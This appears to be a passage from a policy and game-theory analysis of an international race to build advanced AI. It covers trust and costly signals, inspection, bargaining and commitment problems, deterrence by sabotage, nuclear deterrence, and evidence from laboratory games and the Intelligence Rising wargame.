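Two security seekers can therefore avoid a race even if each initially thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to be revisionist. But deeper suspicion narrows the range of stakes that will work, and neither side can calculate that range exactly without knowing the other's payoffs. The method also needs time and a suitable trial. If capabilities jump from unimportant to decisive, states may never get to test each other in a round worth a fifth of the main prize.

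Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev. His withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe persuaded American leaders that he was not an expansionist, because an expansionist would not have made them.

### Does the motive matter at all?

Offensive realists doubt that such reassurance is possible. *The evolution of offensive realism*, by Johnson and Thayer, summarizes their theory as the view that states are self-interested, fearful of one another and eager for power because they must be to survive. John Mearsheimer is the theory's best-known advocate, and Maurizio Tinnirello has applied it to AI. If no state can be confident of another's intentions, each must assume the worst, and a security seeker will race just as a revisionist would.

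Assuming the worst is a poor rule for a rational state, though. An ordinary security seeker that sees a 1 per cent chance that its rival is revisionist, and otherwise expects the rival to hold back, has an expected payoff of −0.11 if it holds back and −1.15 if it races.

A better argument is that costly signals can fail to show whether a rival is revisionist. When states are frightened, even a peaceful one won't dare to send such a signal, and when they feel safe, a revisionist can risk sending one too. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem". Kydd, by contrast, argues that some intermediate signal always exists, so security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

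Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played Kydd's game for money. As Kydd predicted, players cooperated most often in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes. But even with high initial trust, pairs of security seekers cooperated at most 54 per cent of the time, whereas in Kydd's model they always do. With low initial trust and intermediate stakes, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Many players who refused to cooperate were too pessimistic about their partners and earned less as a result. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of rational states but may describe how some people behave. Government leaders may reason better than students, or may face more pressure to assume the worst.

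Offensive realists have a stronger case when the uncertainty is about the situation rather than motives. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if attack has the advantage and in a Stag Hunt if defence does. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate private signal of which game they are in. Both may be sure that they are in a Stag Hunt, and sure that the other is sure, but if one doubts whether the other knows that it is sure, or a doubt arises further along this chain, that is enough to make racing the only equilibrium.

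Two AI competitors could be in this position over the risk of disaster. Suppose two ordinary security seekers know each other's values but have separate, slightly inaccurate estimates of p. Either would race if its estimate were below 4.8 per cent. A state with an estimate of 5 per cent suspects that its rival's may be below 4.8, so it races too, which gives a state with a slightly higher estimate a reason to race, and so on. If errors in either direction are equally likely, this reasoning leads states to race at every estimate up to about 25 per cent. Above that, a security seeker will hold back even if there is only a 50 per cent chance that its rival will too.

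Acharya and Ramsay show that talk often can't repair this kind of failure. Yoder and Haynes reply that Acharya and Ramsay's model leaves out costly signals, so it does not refute Kydd. For AI, governments could also address the problem more directly by publicly accepting a joint assessment of the danger. This would prevent the unravelling, which depends on each side having its own private estimate. A joint assessment could help two contented states that already trust each other's motives, but if the agreed risk were 10 per cent, it would not stop a revisionist that holds back only when the risk is above 50 per cent.

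### Reassurance or threats

Jervis set out two models of conflict in the 1970s that lead to opposite advice. In the *spiral model*, both sides want security and each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral more broadly, as any conflict that feeds itself. In the *deterrence model*, one side is an aggressor that takes concessions as weakness. Reassurance calms a security seeker but invites a revisionist to take advantage, while threats deter a revisionist but provoke a security seeker.

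Suppose that an ordinary security seeker can publicly hold back before its rival decides. A rival that is also a security seeker will follow, but a revisionist will race alone. If the first state races instead, either kind of rival will race too. At p = 10 per cent, holding back first is worthwhile as long as the chance of a revisionist is below 6.05/11, or 55 per cent, compared with 18 per cent when both had to choose at once. The limit is higher because visible restraint can persuade a frightened rival to hold back too. But if the rival is a revisionist, holding back gives it the uncontested race it wanted.

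Glaser argues that Jervis's two models overlook some types of adversary, most importantly the insecure greedy state. The invented revisionist is an insecure greedy state because it wants to win and would also suffer badly if it lost. Concessions tempt it and a military build-up gives it another reason to hurry, so a policy toward it has to combine threats with reassurance. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, cites Thomas Schelling's point that the threat "stop or I'll shoot" works only with the assurance "and if you do I won't".

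The equivalent in an AI race is a promise to match whatever the rival does. Like prompt inspection, a believable promise would deter the revisionist only if the risk were above 20 per cent.

### What inspection can settle

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which comes from observing its actions imperfectly. Inspectors in a data centre can correct misperception by finding out whether a state is training a forbidden system, but they cannot find out whether it wants to train one.

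That may be enough for a security seeker. Suppose that inspectors catch a violation in time with probability q, and that the two states then race on equal terms. At p = 10 per cent, an ordinary security seeker will hold back if the chance that its rival is a revisionist is at most (1.1 + 4.95q)/6.05. The table compares this limit with the penalty that would deter a revisionist from signing an agreement it meant to break.

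| Violations caught in time | Highest chance of a revisionist at which a security seeker holds back | Penalty that deters a revisionist from signing in bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | No penalty works |
| 50% | 59% | 13.5 |
| 80% | 84% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 92% | 1.5 |

Good inspection lets a security seeker hold back even when it strongly distrusts its rival, but it doesn't make the rival trustworthy. Without a penalty for cheating, a revisionist does at least as well by signing an agreement and cheating as by refusing to sign. Refusing leads to an open race, which gives the revisionist a payoff of 2.5. Cheating gives it 16 if undetected and 2.5 if caught.

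If the penalty for cheating is large enough, the revisionist refuses to sign. Its refusal is evidence that it is revisionist, though a security seeker might also refuse because it fears espionage or a false accusation. But the penalty can't persuade the revisionist to join, because keeping the agreement is worth 0 to it and the open race is worth 2.5. The other members would have to offer members-only benefits worth more than 2.5, such as access to jointly developed AI for medicine and industry. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations, the revisionist will join and comply in return for benefits worth 3, provided that a member caught cheating loses them and incurs a penalty of 4.

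If p is 30 per cent, far less is needed to get the revisionist to keep the agreement. It then wants to avoid an open race, and it will comply even without benefits or penalties if inspectors catch at least 76 per cent of violations in time.

Inspection may even provoke conflict when a stronger state's motives are in doubt. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Hobbesian Trap* also models a major power deciding whether to attack a small country that may have a powerful weapon. A fearful power attacks if the weapon probably exists, and a greedy one if it probably does not. Suppose the fearful power attacks when the chance is above 60 per cent and the greedy one when it is below 30. A country with a 40 per cent chance of having the weapon is safe from both types as long as they remain uncertain. Once inspectors publish the truth, either finding will make one of the two types want to attack.

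A state that is behind in AI might resist inspection because it fears that proof of its weakness would encourage a revisionist state that is ahead. The leading state could easily mistake this reluctance for evidence of a secret project.

### Costly signals about AI

Much of what governments and companies do to seem responsible about AI would reveal little about their ambitions. The hypothetical revisionist loses as much in a disaster as the ordinary security seeker, so it also has reason to fund safety research, publish safety standards and warn about loss of control. These actions show that a state takes the danger seriously, but not what it would do with a safe and decisive AI.

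A laggard's call for a pause is also weak evidence of its intentions. The leader would give up more than the laggard, so a laggard might propose a pause whether or not it is revisionist. An offer by the leader to slow down and let its advantage shrink is more informative, because a revisionist leader would be giving up its best chance of the prize.

Steps that reduce a state's chance of winning any later race come closest to meeting Kydd's requirement. For example, a state could put some of its advanced chips under joint control or accept a limit on computing power that its rival can verify. The payoff gap between winning and losing is 30 for the revisionist and 11 for the ordinary security seeker, so each percentage point drop in the chance of winning lowers the revisionist's expected payoff nearly three times as much. A security seeker that goes on to reach an agreement avoids this loss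 because there is no race. The signal distinguishes a revisionist less clearly from a very fearful security seeker, whose gap is 15.75.

Yoder identifies three reasons why reassurance is harder than showing resolve, and all three apply to AI. A state that expects to grow stronger has an incentive to appear modest until it can do as it likes, so several years of restraint by a laggard that is steadily acquiring chips prove little. Signals of reassurance also tend to leave an honest sender more vulnerable. And a frightened government may look just like a revisionist if it refuses to open its data centres for fear of what its rival could learn or steal there.

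Yoder's third difficulty is that observers may not know which goal explains an action. A huge data centre could serve commerce, science or conquest, and a revisionist that wants to hide its aims will offer the most innocent explanation. Yoder also notes that the greediest states often don't hide their aims, because they would rather pursue them at once. In Schweller's terms, jackals, which have limited revisionist aims, are more likely to pose as harmless than wolves, whose aims are unlimited.

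In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. A state that visibly built only civilian systems would then give up something a revisionist values. But if the most capable civilian AI could itself bring dominance, a revisionist could gain that dominance while keeping every promise about military systems.

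## Bargaining, sabotage and preventive attack

In most race models, players can only race or hold back. Real governments can also pay a rival to stop, demand a share of what it builds, or attack its data centres. Adding these options to the models makes a deal with a revisionist state look more achievable, but it also gives states satisfied with the status quo a reason to use force.

### Why a deal should be possible

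*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that both sides suffer losses in a war. If two states knew how a war was likely to end, they could agree on a similar result beforehand and avoid those losses. An explanation of why rational states fight must therefore show what prevents such an agreement, not just that each state thinks war is worth the losses.

In Fearon's example, two players have to divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all the money. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the *bargaining range*.

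Greed narrows the range of agreements that both sides prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what a state hopes to gain. If one player wants the money so much that a $20 loss bothers it no more than a $5 loss normally would, it will demand at least $45, and the other will still accept anything above $30. Fearon criticizes scholars for assuming that rational states can be in a deadlock, where no agreement is better for both than war. Deadlock in a race model means only that the players prefer an open race to the status quo. They might still prefer some third arrangement to both.

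### What gets in the way

States may fail to find a deal because each knows things the other does not. If both players in the example are certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting and no split will satisfy both. They could compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and revealing how it plans to win might ruin the plan. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, which may have deliberately hidden its strength. Two governments with secret AI systems could easily misjudge each other in the same way.

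The other obstacle is a *commitment problem*, in which both states would prefer a deal to fighting but at least one would have a reason to break it later. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 game, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55, and no split can give both players that much. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often so large. Even in July 1914, leaders did not think that one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached. Smaller first-strike advantages still reduce the number of workable deals.

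Fearon thinks a commitment problem caused by a shift in power is more common. A state that expects to be weaker later may attack now because it fears the peace terms its stronger rival will be able to demand, even if it does not expect the rival ever to attack. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, not a war of conquest.

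### How AI could make a satisfied state dissatisfied

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from fighting than from its present share of whatever is in dispute. Let q be that share, w its chance of winning a war and f the fraction of the benefits that war would destroy. The state is dissatisfied if

w(1 − f) > q.

Whether a state is dissatisfied in this sense depends on its power as well as what it wants. A greedy state is satisfied if it has no chance of winning, while a fairly modest state is dissatisfied if its share is too small for its strength.

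Suppose that two states each have half the benefits and an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the total. Both are satisfied, because each could expect only 45 per cent from fighting. Then one develops better AI, and its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent. It can now expect 72 per cent from fighting, so it is dissatisfied with half, although its goals have not changed. Its rival would rather concede 72 per cent and keep 28 per cent than fight for an expected 18 per cent.

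But if the rival sees the shift coming, it can fight earlier, while it still expects 45 per cent. The rising state would like to promise that it will never demand 72 per cent, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. The most it can do is hand over everything in dispute until the shift happens. Let w₁ and w₂ be the rising state's chances of winning before and after, and let δ be how much the declining state values a benefit after the shift compared with the same benefit now. Powell's payoffs imply that the declining state will attack if

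(δw₂ − w₁)(1 − f) > f.

When the shift is sudden or the declining state is very patient, δ is close to 1 and the condition becomes Powell's, (w₂ − w₁)(1 − f) > f.

| Fraction of the benefits that war destroys | Sudden shift that is too large to bargain away |
|---|---|
| 2% | More than 2 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 30% | More than 43 points |

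If the states start with an even chance of winning, that chance cannot shift by more than 50 percentage points, so a war that would destroy a third or more of the benefits is never worth starting to prevent the shift.

Slower shifts in power are easier to manage. Suppose the declining state discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and war destroys a tenth of what is at stake. A steady rise in the other state's chance of winning, from 50 to 80 per cent, then leads to war only if it takes less than about five years. If it takes slightly longer, the rising state can prevent war, but only by conceding nearly everything until the rise is complete. AI might shift power faster than that. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers a takeoff to superintelligence that lasts months to years.

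In this model, a state that is content with the status quo may still attack. Both sides in Fearon's account understand each other completely, so signals of motive that might reassure a suspicious rival would not help. Ambition still matters, because states that care more about the stakes will go to war over a smaller shift in power.

Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets "compensation", the old European practice in which a power that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example of this. A leader in AI could similarly give its rival advanced chips or shared control of its largest data centres. The pact in *The IAEA Solution*, in which the leader shares older discoveries to keep the gap constant, works on the same principle.

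Powell adds that a state may attack because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive America to war or dictatorship, and wondered whether America had a duty to start the war at the best moment. A state satisfied with the status quo could consider attacking for the same reason if it had to keep up with a revisionist state's AI indefinitely.

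### Buying off a revisionist

When an ordinary security seeker faces the invented revisionist at p = 10 per cent, the open race is worth −6.05 to the security seeker and 2.5 to the revisionist. If they could rely on each other's promises, both would gain from an agreement to hold back in return for a transfer of between 2.5 and 6.05 points to the revisionist. This assumes that the security seeker loses one point for every point the revisionist receives. The transfer could be a share of the benefits of ordinary AI or something unrelated.

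However, the revisionist could accept the payment and race in secret. If nobody caught it in time, it would keep the payment and also gain 16 from racing alone. The next table shows how large the payment must be to make cheating unprofitable when there is no other penalty. An ordinary security seeker would pay up to 6.05 and a very fearful one up to 8.19, because that is what each would lose in an open race.

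| Violations caught in time | Payment the revisionist needs | Would an ordinary security seeker pay? | Would a very fearful one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9.4 | No | No |
| 80% | 6.5 | No | Yes |
| 90% | 4.3 | Yes | Yes |
| All | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |

Fear makes a security seeker harder to reassure, but also willing to give up more for peace. Without fairly good inspection, though, neither competitor would give up enough to secure it. These figures come from applying Fearon's reasoning to the simple race model, and no published AI race model includes this bargain.

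An offer to pay revisionists not to race also gives contented states a reason to pose as revisionists and threaten to race. The payer can start with a small offer and raise it if the other side refuses. Powell describes Britain and France's concessions to Germany in the 1930s as a series of such offers, which the two countries hoped would eventually be enough.

That episode also shows why concessions can fail to prevent war even when both sides know what concessions would be needed. In the simplest bargaining models, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants always prefers making concessions to fighting. Yet Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Powell explains such cases by arguing that nobody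 can enforce the agreement that would satisfy the aggressor.

What a state concedes matters because some concessions also make the recipient more powerful. Czechoslovakia in 1938 was both a prize and a source of military strength, so conceding part of it to Germany weakened Germany's opponents in any later dispute. Powell reports Fearon's earlier result that a state will keep conceding territory without a war if each piece changes the balance of power only slightly. A revisionist could therefore gain a great deal peacefully. War becomes likely when one concession causes a large shift in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. Medicines and money are therefore safer to offer a revisionist than chips, although chips may be what a frightened laggard most needs.

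### When there is only one throne

Some aims, such as being the world's dominant power, seem impossible to share. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could make war rational, but he thinks such prizes are rare because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. In 1898, for example, President McKinley considered buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. A prize can also be allocated by lottery, as Mafia bosses have done with construction contracts. In practice, custom and domestic politics often rule out such solutions. For example, it seems nobody proposed alternating between candidates for the Spanish throne in the dispute that preceded the 1870 war between France and Prussia.

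Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle. War is a destructive lottery for the prize, so both sides would do better with a lottery that had the same odds but no fighting. The same reasoning applies to an AI race between the invented revisionists. At p = 10 per cent they are in Deadlock, and an open race is worth 2.5 to each, but they could instead toss a coin and let the winner build the AI slowly and safely. If building it that way eliminated the risk of disaster, the arrangement would be worth 5 to each before the toss.

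After the toss, however, the loser would get −10 by keeping its promise and 2.5 by starting a race. The winner could offer to compensate it, but would have no reason to pay once it was dominant. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand to bind itself after achieving such dominance. He suggests one possible exception, building the restraint into the AI itself. Its developers could instruct it not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a successor without the same restriction. He doubts that the United States would limit itself that much, and a revisionist leader would be even less likely to.

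Ordinary payments are also less effective when aims are indivisible, because a state that wants to be first may care little about being richer. In the earlier example with perfect inspection, the security seeker would pay up to 6.05 and the revisionist needed 2.5, so a deal is possible only if the revisionist values the payment at 41 per cent or more of its cost to the security seeker. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations, this threshold rises to 71 per cent.

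A deal that benefits a country might not benefit its rulers. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war over a settlement that would leave the country better off, if fighting makes the faction more likely to stay in power. For the same reason, a ruler who expected AI to make his position permanent could refuse a generous offer to his country unless it also protected him.

### Deterrence by sabotage

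If nobody can enforce a promise not to race, competitors could rely on their ability to wreck each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face preventive sabotage by its rivals, from covert interference with AI training to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default situation among AI powers and that governments should try to make it more stable.

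Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as leader and China as saboteur. He estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China then acts forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will work as described. The estimates are his personal judgements, but they show how a plausible argument becomes much less likely to hold when several steps must all succeed.

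At the second step, China might prefer to copy American advances quickly rather than sabotage them. It might also hesitate because no obvious event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable. The leader could add computing power gradually so that no single increase seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that uncertainty can deter too, and that a saboteur could start with cyberattacks and become more violent only if the leader ignored them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises the more basic objection that neither country has a credible threat of this kind short of using nuclear weapons.

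The simple race model shows how much MAIM depends on the assumption that states compete out of insecurity. Suppose one state has started racing, and its rival can either join the race or use sabotage. The sabotage is certain to restore the status quo but might start a war as bad as an AI disaster. At p = 10 per cent, an ordinary security seeker would choose sabotage if the chance of war were below 30 per cent, and a very fearful one if it were below 41 per cent. An evenly matched revisionist wouldn't choose sabotage even with no chance of war, because it prefers the open race to the status quo.

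A revisionist would want to restore the status quo only if it were so far behind that its chance of winning the race was below about 41 per cent. Otherwise it would use sabotage to get ahead. Delaney thinks America would probably escalate if China damaged American AI projects while rushing to build its own. He expects that a China frightened enough to attack would also accept limits on its own AI. That expectation is reasonable for a security seeker, but a revisionist might attack to get ahead in the race.

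The threat is also less effective against a revisionist that races. If sabotage only returns the world to the status quo, a revisionist loses nothing by trying. When sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, it deters the invented revisionist from racing alone only if being sabotaged also makes it lose more than 4 points. If sabotage works half the time, the loss must exceed 16 points. Harsher attacks inflict larger losses, but they are also more likely to lead to war.

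*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), models sabotage as something states actually carry out. The United States and China play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and AI-enabled "wonder weapons", each of which makes the situation less stable. Adding risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, can make cooperation to stop the technology spreading possible again.

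In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, repetition made restraint easier because a player that cheated faced a permanent race. Repetition may not help here, as Fearon's gunslinger example illustrates, because a player that has been eliminated cannot punish its attacker later. Root's hopeful result also depends on how much the players want to win. When each additional AI brings its own danger, revisionists will still follow a rival into a race at risks that would deter an ordinary security seeker.

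Leaders who expect sabotage must decide whether to protect their data centres. Delaney says that supporters of MAIM could build them far from towns and leave them somewhat open to cyberattack, so that rivals could stop them without killing many people. This vulnerability might reassure a security-seeking rival, but it would also be useful to a revisionist. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of the race. One advantage of resilience is that America could adopt it without first working out what its rival wants.

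### What a winner could take from a nuclear power

All these calculations assume that winning the race is worth a great deal. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argued that such calculations overstate the value of winning when the loser has nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and only about 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. That would remain true even if China or America became much richer or had better conventional weapons. To overcome this deterrent, a state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched or block nearly all of them afterwards.

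Fearon thinks neither a disarming attack nor a near-perfect missile shield is likely. A disarming attack would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together in advance, and the defender could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or hide submarines in large lakes. A near-perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to smuggle bombs into the country instead. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI capable of controlling people's minds. Without such an AI, the outcome of a conflict between nuclear powers would still depend more on which side is willing to run more risk than on which side is stronger.

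If the argument is right, a winner gains less (V) and a loser suffers less (L). Suppose the hypothetical revisionist could seize 8 points less from an equally ambitious nuclear rival, so that V falls from 20 to 12 and L rises from −10 to −2. The risk at which two such revisionists can hold back without inspection then falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. But they are still in Deadlock below 20 per cent, because that limit depends on V + L, which hasn't changed. Deadlock persists because the winner also gains at other countries' expense, and nuclear weapons don't protect countries that have neither their own nor an ally willing to use them.

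Fearon says a revisionist state that was first to get AI that greatly improved its targeting might find it easier to seize territory in some places, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. He expects AI to favour defenders overall, since attackers have to expose themselves by moving. A revisionist therefore has the most to gain if it wants weakly defended territory or influence over smaller states. Fearon's argument is mainly reassuring for an ordinary security seeker with nuclear weapons. If losing is worth −2 to it instead of −10, the trust it needs at p = 10 per cent falls from 82 to 55 per cent.

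Leaders will act on these lower values only if they believe them. Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to become invulnerable could attack to prevent it, which he compares to Japan's desperation in 1941. A state that had already built AGI might also attack to keep its monopoly. Similarly, a leader who overestimates what victory would bring will behave like a revisionist with a larger prize.

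Mueller thinks large attacks will remain fairly easy to deter because their consequences are obvious. Small acts of sabotage are harder to deter, especially if the victim can't prove who was responsible, and some would take few resources to carry out. Nuclear weapons may therefore deter an all-out preventive war but not the sabotage that could lead to one. He advises governments that are ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. But he notes that AI companies have more influence over such beliefs than governments do, and a strong incentive to make AGI sound transformative because that attracts investors.

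## Experiments: laboratory games, wargames and language models

The models so far assume that players act on their payoffs. Experiments can test whether real people do so. They can also test whether greed and fear affect people differently, because an experimenter can raise the reward for exploiting a partner without changing the loss from being exploited. Wargames and simulations lack this control, but they add rival governments, secrecy and weapons.

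### Separating greed from fear

People may refuse to contribute to a joint effort even when they would all benefit from it. *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) gives two reasons. One is greed, because people can enjoy the result for free if the effort succeeds without them. The other is fear of being "suckered", because they lose what they put in if it fails. A promise to refund contributions if the effort fails would remove the fear but not the greed, so in principle an experimenter can study either motive alone.

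Fear is harder to isolate in a game between two people. Simpson tested whether men defect out of greed and women out of fear, using a separate game for each motive, but the experiments supported only the claim about greed. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* suggests that the fear game did not create fear, because nobody in it risked exploitation. A new game with unequal payoffs restored that risk, and experiments with it supported the claim about fear too. The differences between men and women depended partly on what they expected of their partners.

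In *Cooperation in PD Games* (2001), Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues varied the two motives separately across four Prisoner's Dilemmas. They set the payoffs for exploiting a partner (greed) and for being exploited (fear) high or low, and kept the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection the same. Both motives affected cooperation. Greed had the larger effect, according to *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024). People who had already reached the best shared outcome in a coordination game, the type that includes the Stag Hunt, were more likely to cooperate later when they had a reason to cheat. This is mildly encouraging for trial agreements between rivals.

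In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Fear best explained why people cooperated more in some one-shot games than in others. Greed best explained the differences between games that people repeated a fixed number of times. Mengel concluded that making cooperation less risky is likely to be more promising than reducing temptation. For an AI race, that would favour inspection over shrinking the prize. But AI competitors make many decisions over several years and expect the race to end, so their situation is closer to the repeated games, where greed mattered more.

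The finding about fear may also be fragile. Gächter and colleagues re-examined the 73 games in Mengel's data that people played once or with changing partners. A few were not true Prisoner's Dilemmas, and in many others the two players together earned at least as much when one exploited the other as when both cooperated. Removing both kinds left 36 games. The estimated effect of fear shrank by more than four-fifths and was no longer distinguishable from zero, although halving the sample also makes a real effect harder to detect.

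They then ran their own experiments. Two players who both cooperated earned 500 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 600 or 800, two players who both defected earned 200 or 400 each, and a player who cooperated alone lost either 55 or 90 per cent of the mutual-defection payoff. These alternatives combined to make eight games. In the first study, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk played all eight, and saw no results until the end. In the second study, 1,609 online workers played one game each.

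For each incentive, the table compares average cooperation in the four games where it was high with the four where it was low. The differences are in percentage points, calculated from the rates Gächter and colleagues report for each game.

| Incentive | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| More greed | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| More fear | −2 | −3 | −1 |
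| More to gain from mutual cooperation | +10 | +5 | +8 |

Fear had no statistically significant effect in any group. Greed clearly reduced cooperation only among people who played several games. Gächter and colleagues note that these players may learn from experience, or may feel they ought to respond to the payoffs because nothing else changes between games. The gain from mutual cooperation was the only incentive that mattered in all three groups, and the only one that mattered in a preliminary experiment in which 62 people played 15 games.

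### Applying the results to a race

In the simple race model, nobody could vary these three incentives independently. Two racers are equally likely to win, so the payoff from mutual racing is halfway between the payoff from racing alone and the payoff from holding back alone. It follows that

fear = greed + gain from mutual restraint.

Changing what a player wants therefore alters at least two of the three. The next table starts with two of the invented revisionists at p = 30 per cent, where they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and then raises the stakes in two ways.

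| | Greed | Fear | Gain from mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Winning is worth 5 points more | 11.5 | 12.25 | 0.75 |
| A rival's win is 5 points worse | 8 | 12.25 | 4.25 |

Both changes increase fear by the same amount. The larger prize also increases greed and removes most of the gain from mutual restraint, so people who responded like the volunteers would cooperate less. A worse defeat leaves greed unchanged and increases the gain from mutual restraint, so the same people would cooperate more. On this evidence, ambition harms cooperation more than dread of the rival does. This prediction combines the race model with experiments that involved neither AI nor a shared disaster, and it applies only to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, greater dread of defeat makes restraint harder.

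The volunteers also departed from the theory in a way that matters for revisionists. Someone who cares only about money should defect in all eight games, but in the second study between 47 and 64 per cent of players cooperated, depending on the game. With the same payoffs, a player who was certain that the partner would cooperate was about 57 percentage points more likely to cooperate than one who was certain that the partner would defect. Players' own choices may explain part of this link, because people often assume that others will act as they do. Even so, many players seem to have treated a Prisoner's Dilemma as if it were a Stag Hunt.

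If governments did the same, trust could restrain some states that it cannot restrain in the models. The experiments give little reason to expect this of a determined revisionist. An experimenter can offer someone a revisionist's payoffs but cannot make them care more about the prize than about fairness or their own self-image. In the race model's terms, a volunteer who passes up extra money to cooperate is not greedy. The stakes were also tiny. Players in the second study earned an average of $3.13 for about 15 minutes, and the worst outcome was to earn a little less. The results are better evidence of how ordinary people respond to changes in incentives than of how often a government would resist the chance to dominate its rivals.

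### Losing teams in an AI wargame

Players of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the race to build advanced AI, sometimes responded to falling behind by attacking. Two of the game's four teams play the US and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. A team can take up to two policy actions and must decide how to divide its AI research, and it may keep its actions or its research decisions secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, sometimes with the help of dice.

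*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Companies usually sided with their own governments, so the race tended to be between an American bloc and a Chinese one. In "quite a few games", the trailing bloc attacked near the end to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

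The facilitators mostly attribute these attacks to fear. Without a treaty guaranteeing other states' independence, the losing side could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. The facilitators report that good safety work often came to nothing because a state that was behind started a conflict to avoid living permanently under its rival's values. Such an attack resembles a preventive war by a declining power.

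That explanation is hard to confirm because the rules also gave every team a reason to want victory for its own sake. Each team had its own victory conditions, which it could work towards by accumulating military, cyber or diplomatic power. A losing player might attack because the state they represented was in danger or because they wanted to win the game.

The kind of attack a state chooses can suggest its motive. A state that only wants safety can settle for wrecking its rival's project, while a revisionist would rather steal it. In one of the paper's examples, China and Tencent launch a cyber operation to halt Alphabet's project or, if the project succeeds, to be in a position to take the technology. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. It let a laggard become a leader at the last moment, which suggests that some players wanted more than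 to prevent a rival's victory. But a frightened state might also steal the technology if it doubted that sabotage would work for long.

In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took control of its chip factories, mainly because of their importance for AI. Seizing territory is typical of a revisionist state, but here too, a government that feared falling behind might do it purely for the chips. The disruption slowed American companies considerably but did not stop AI progress.

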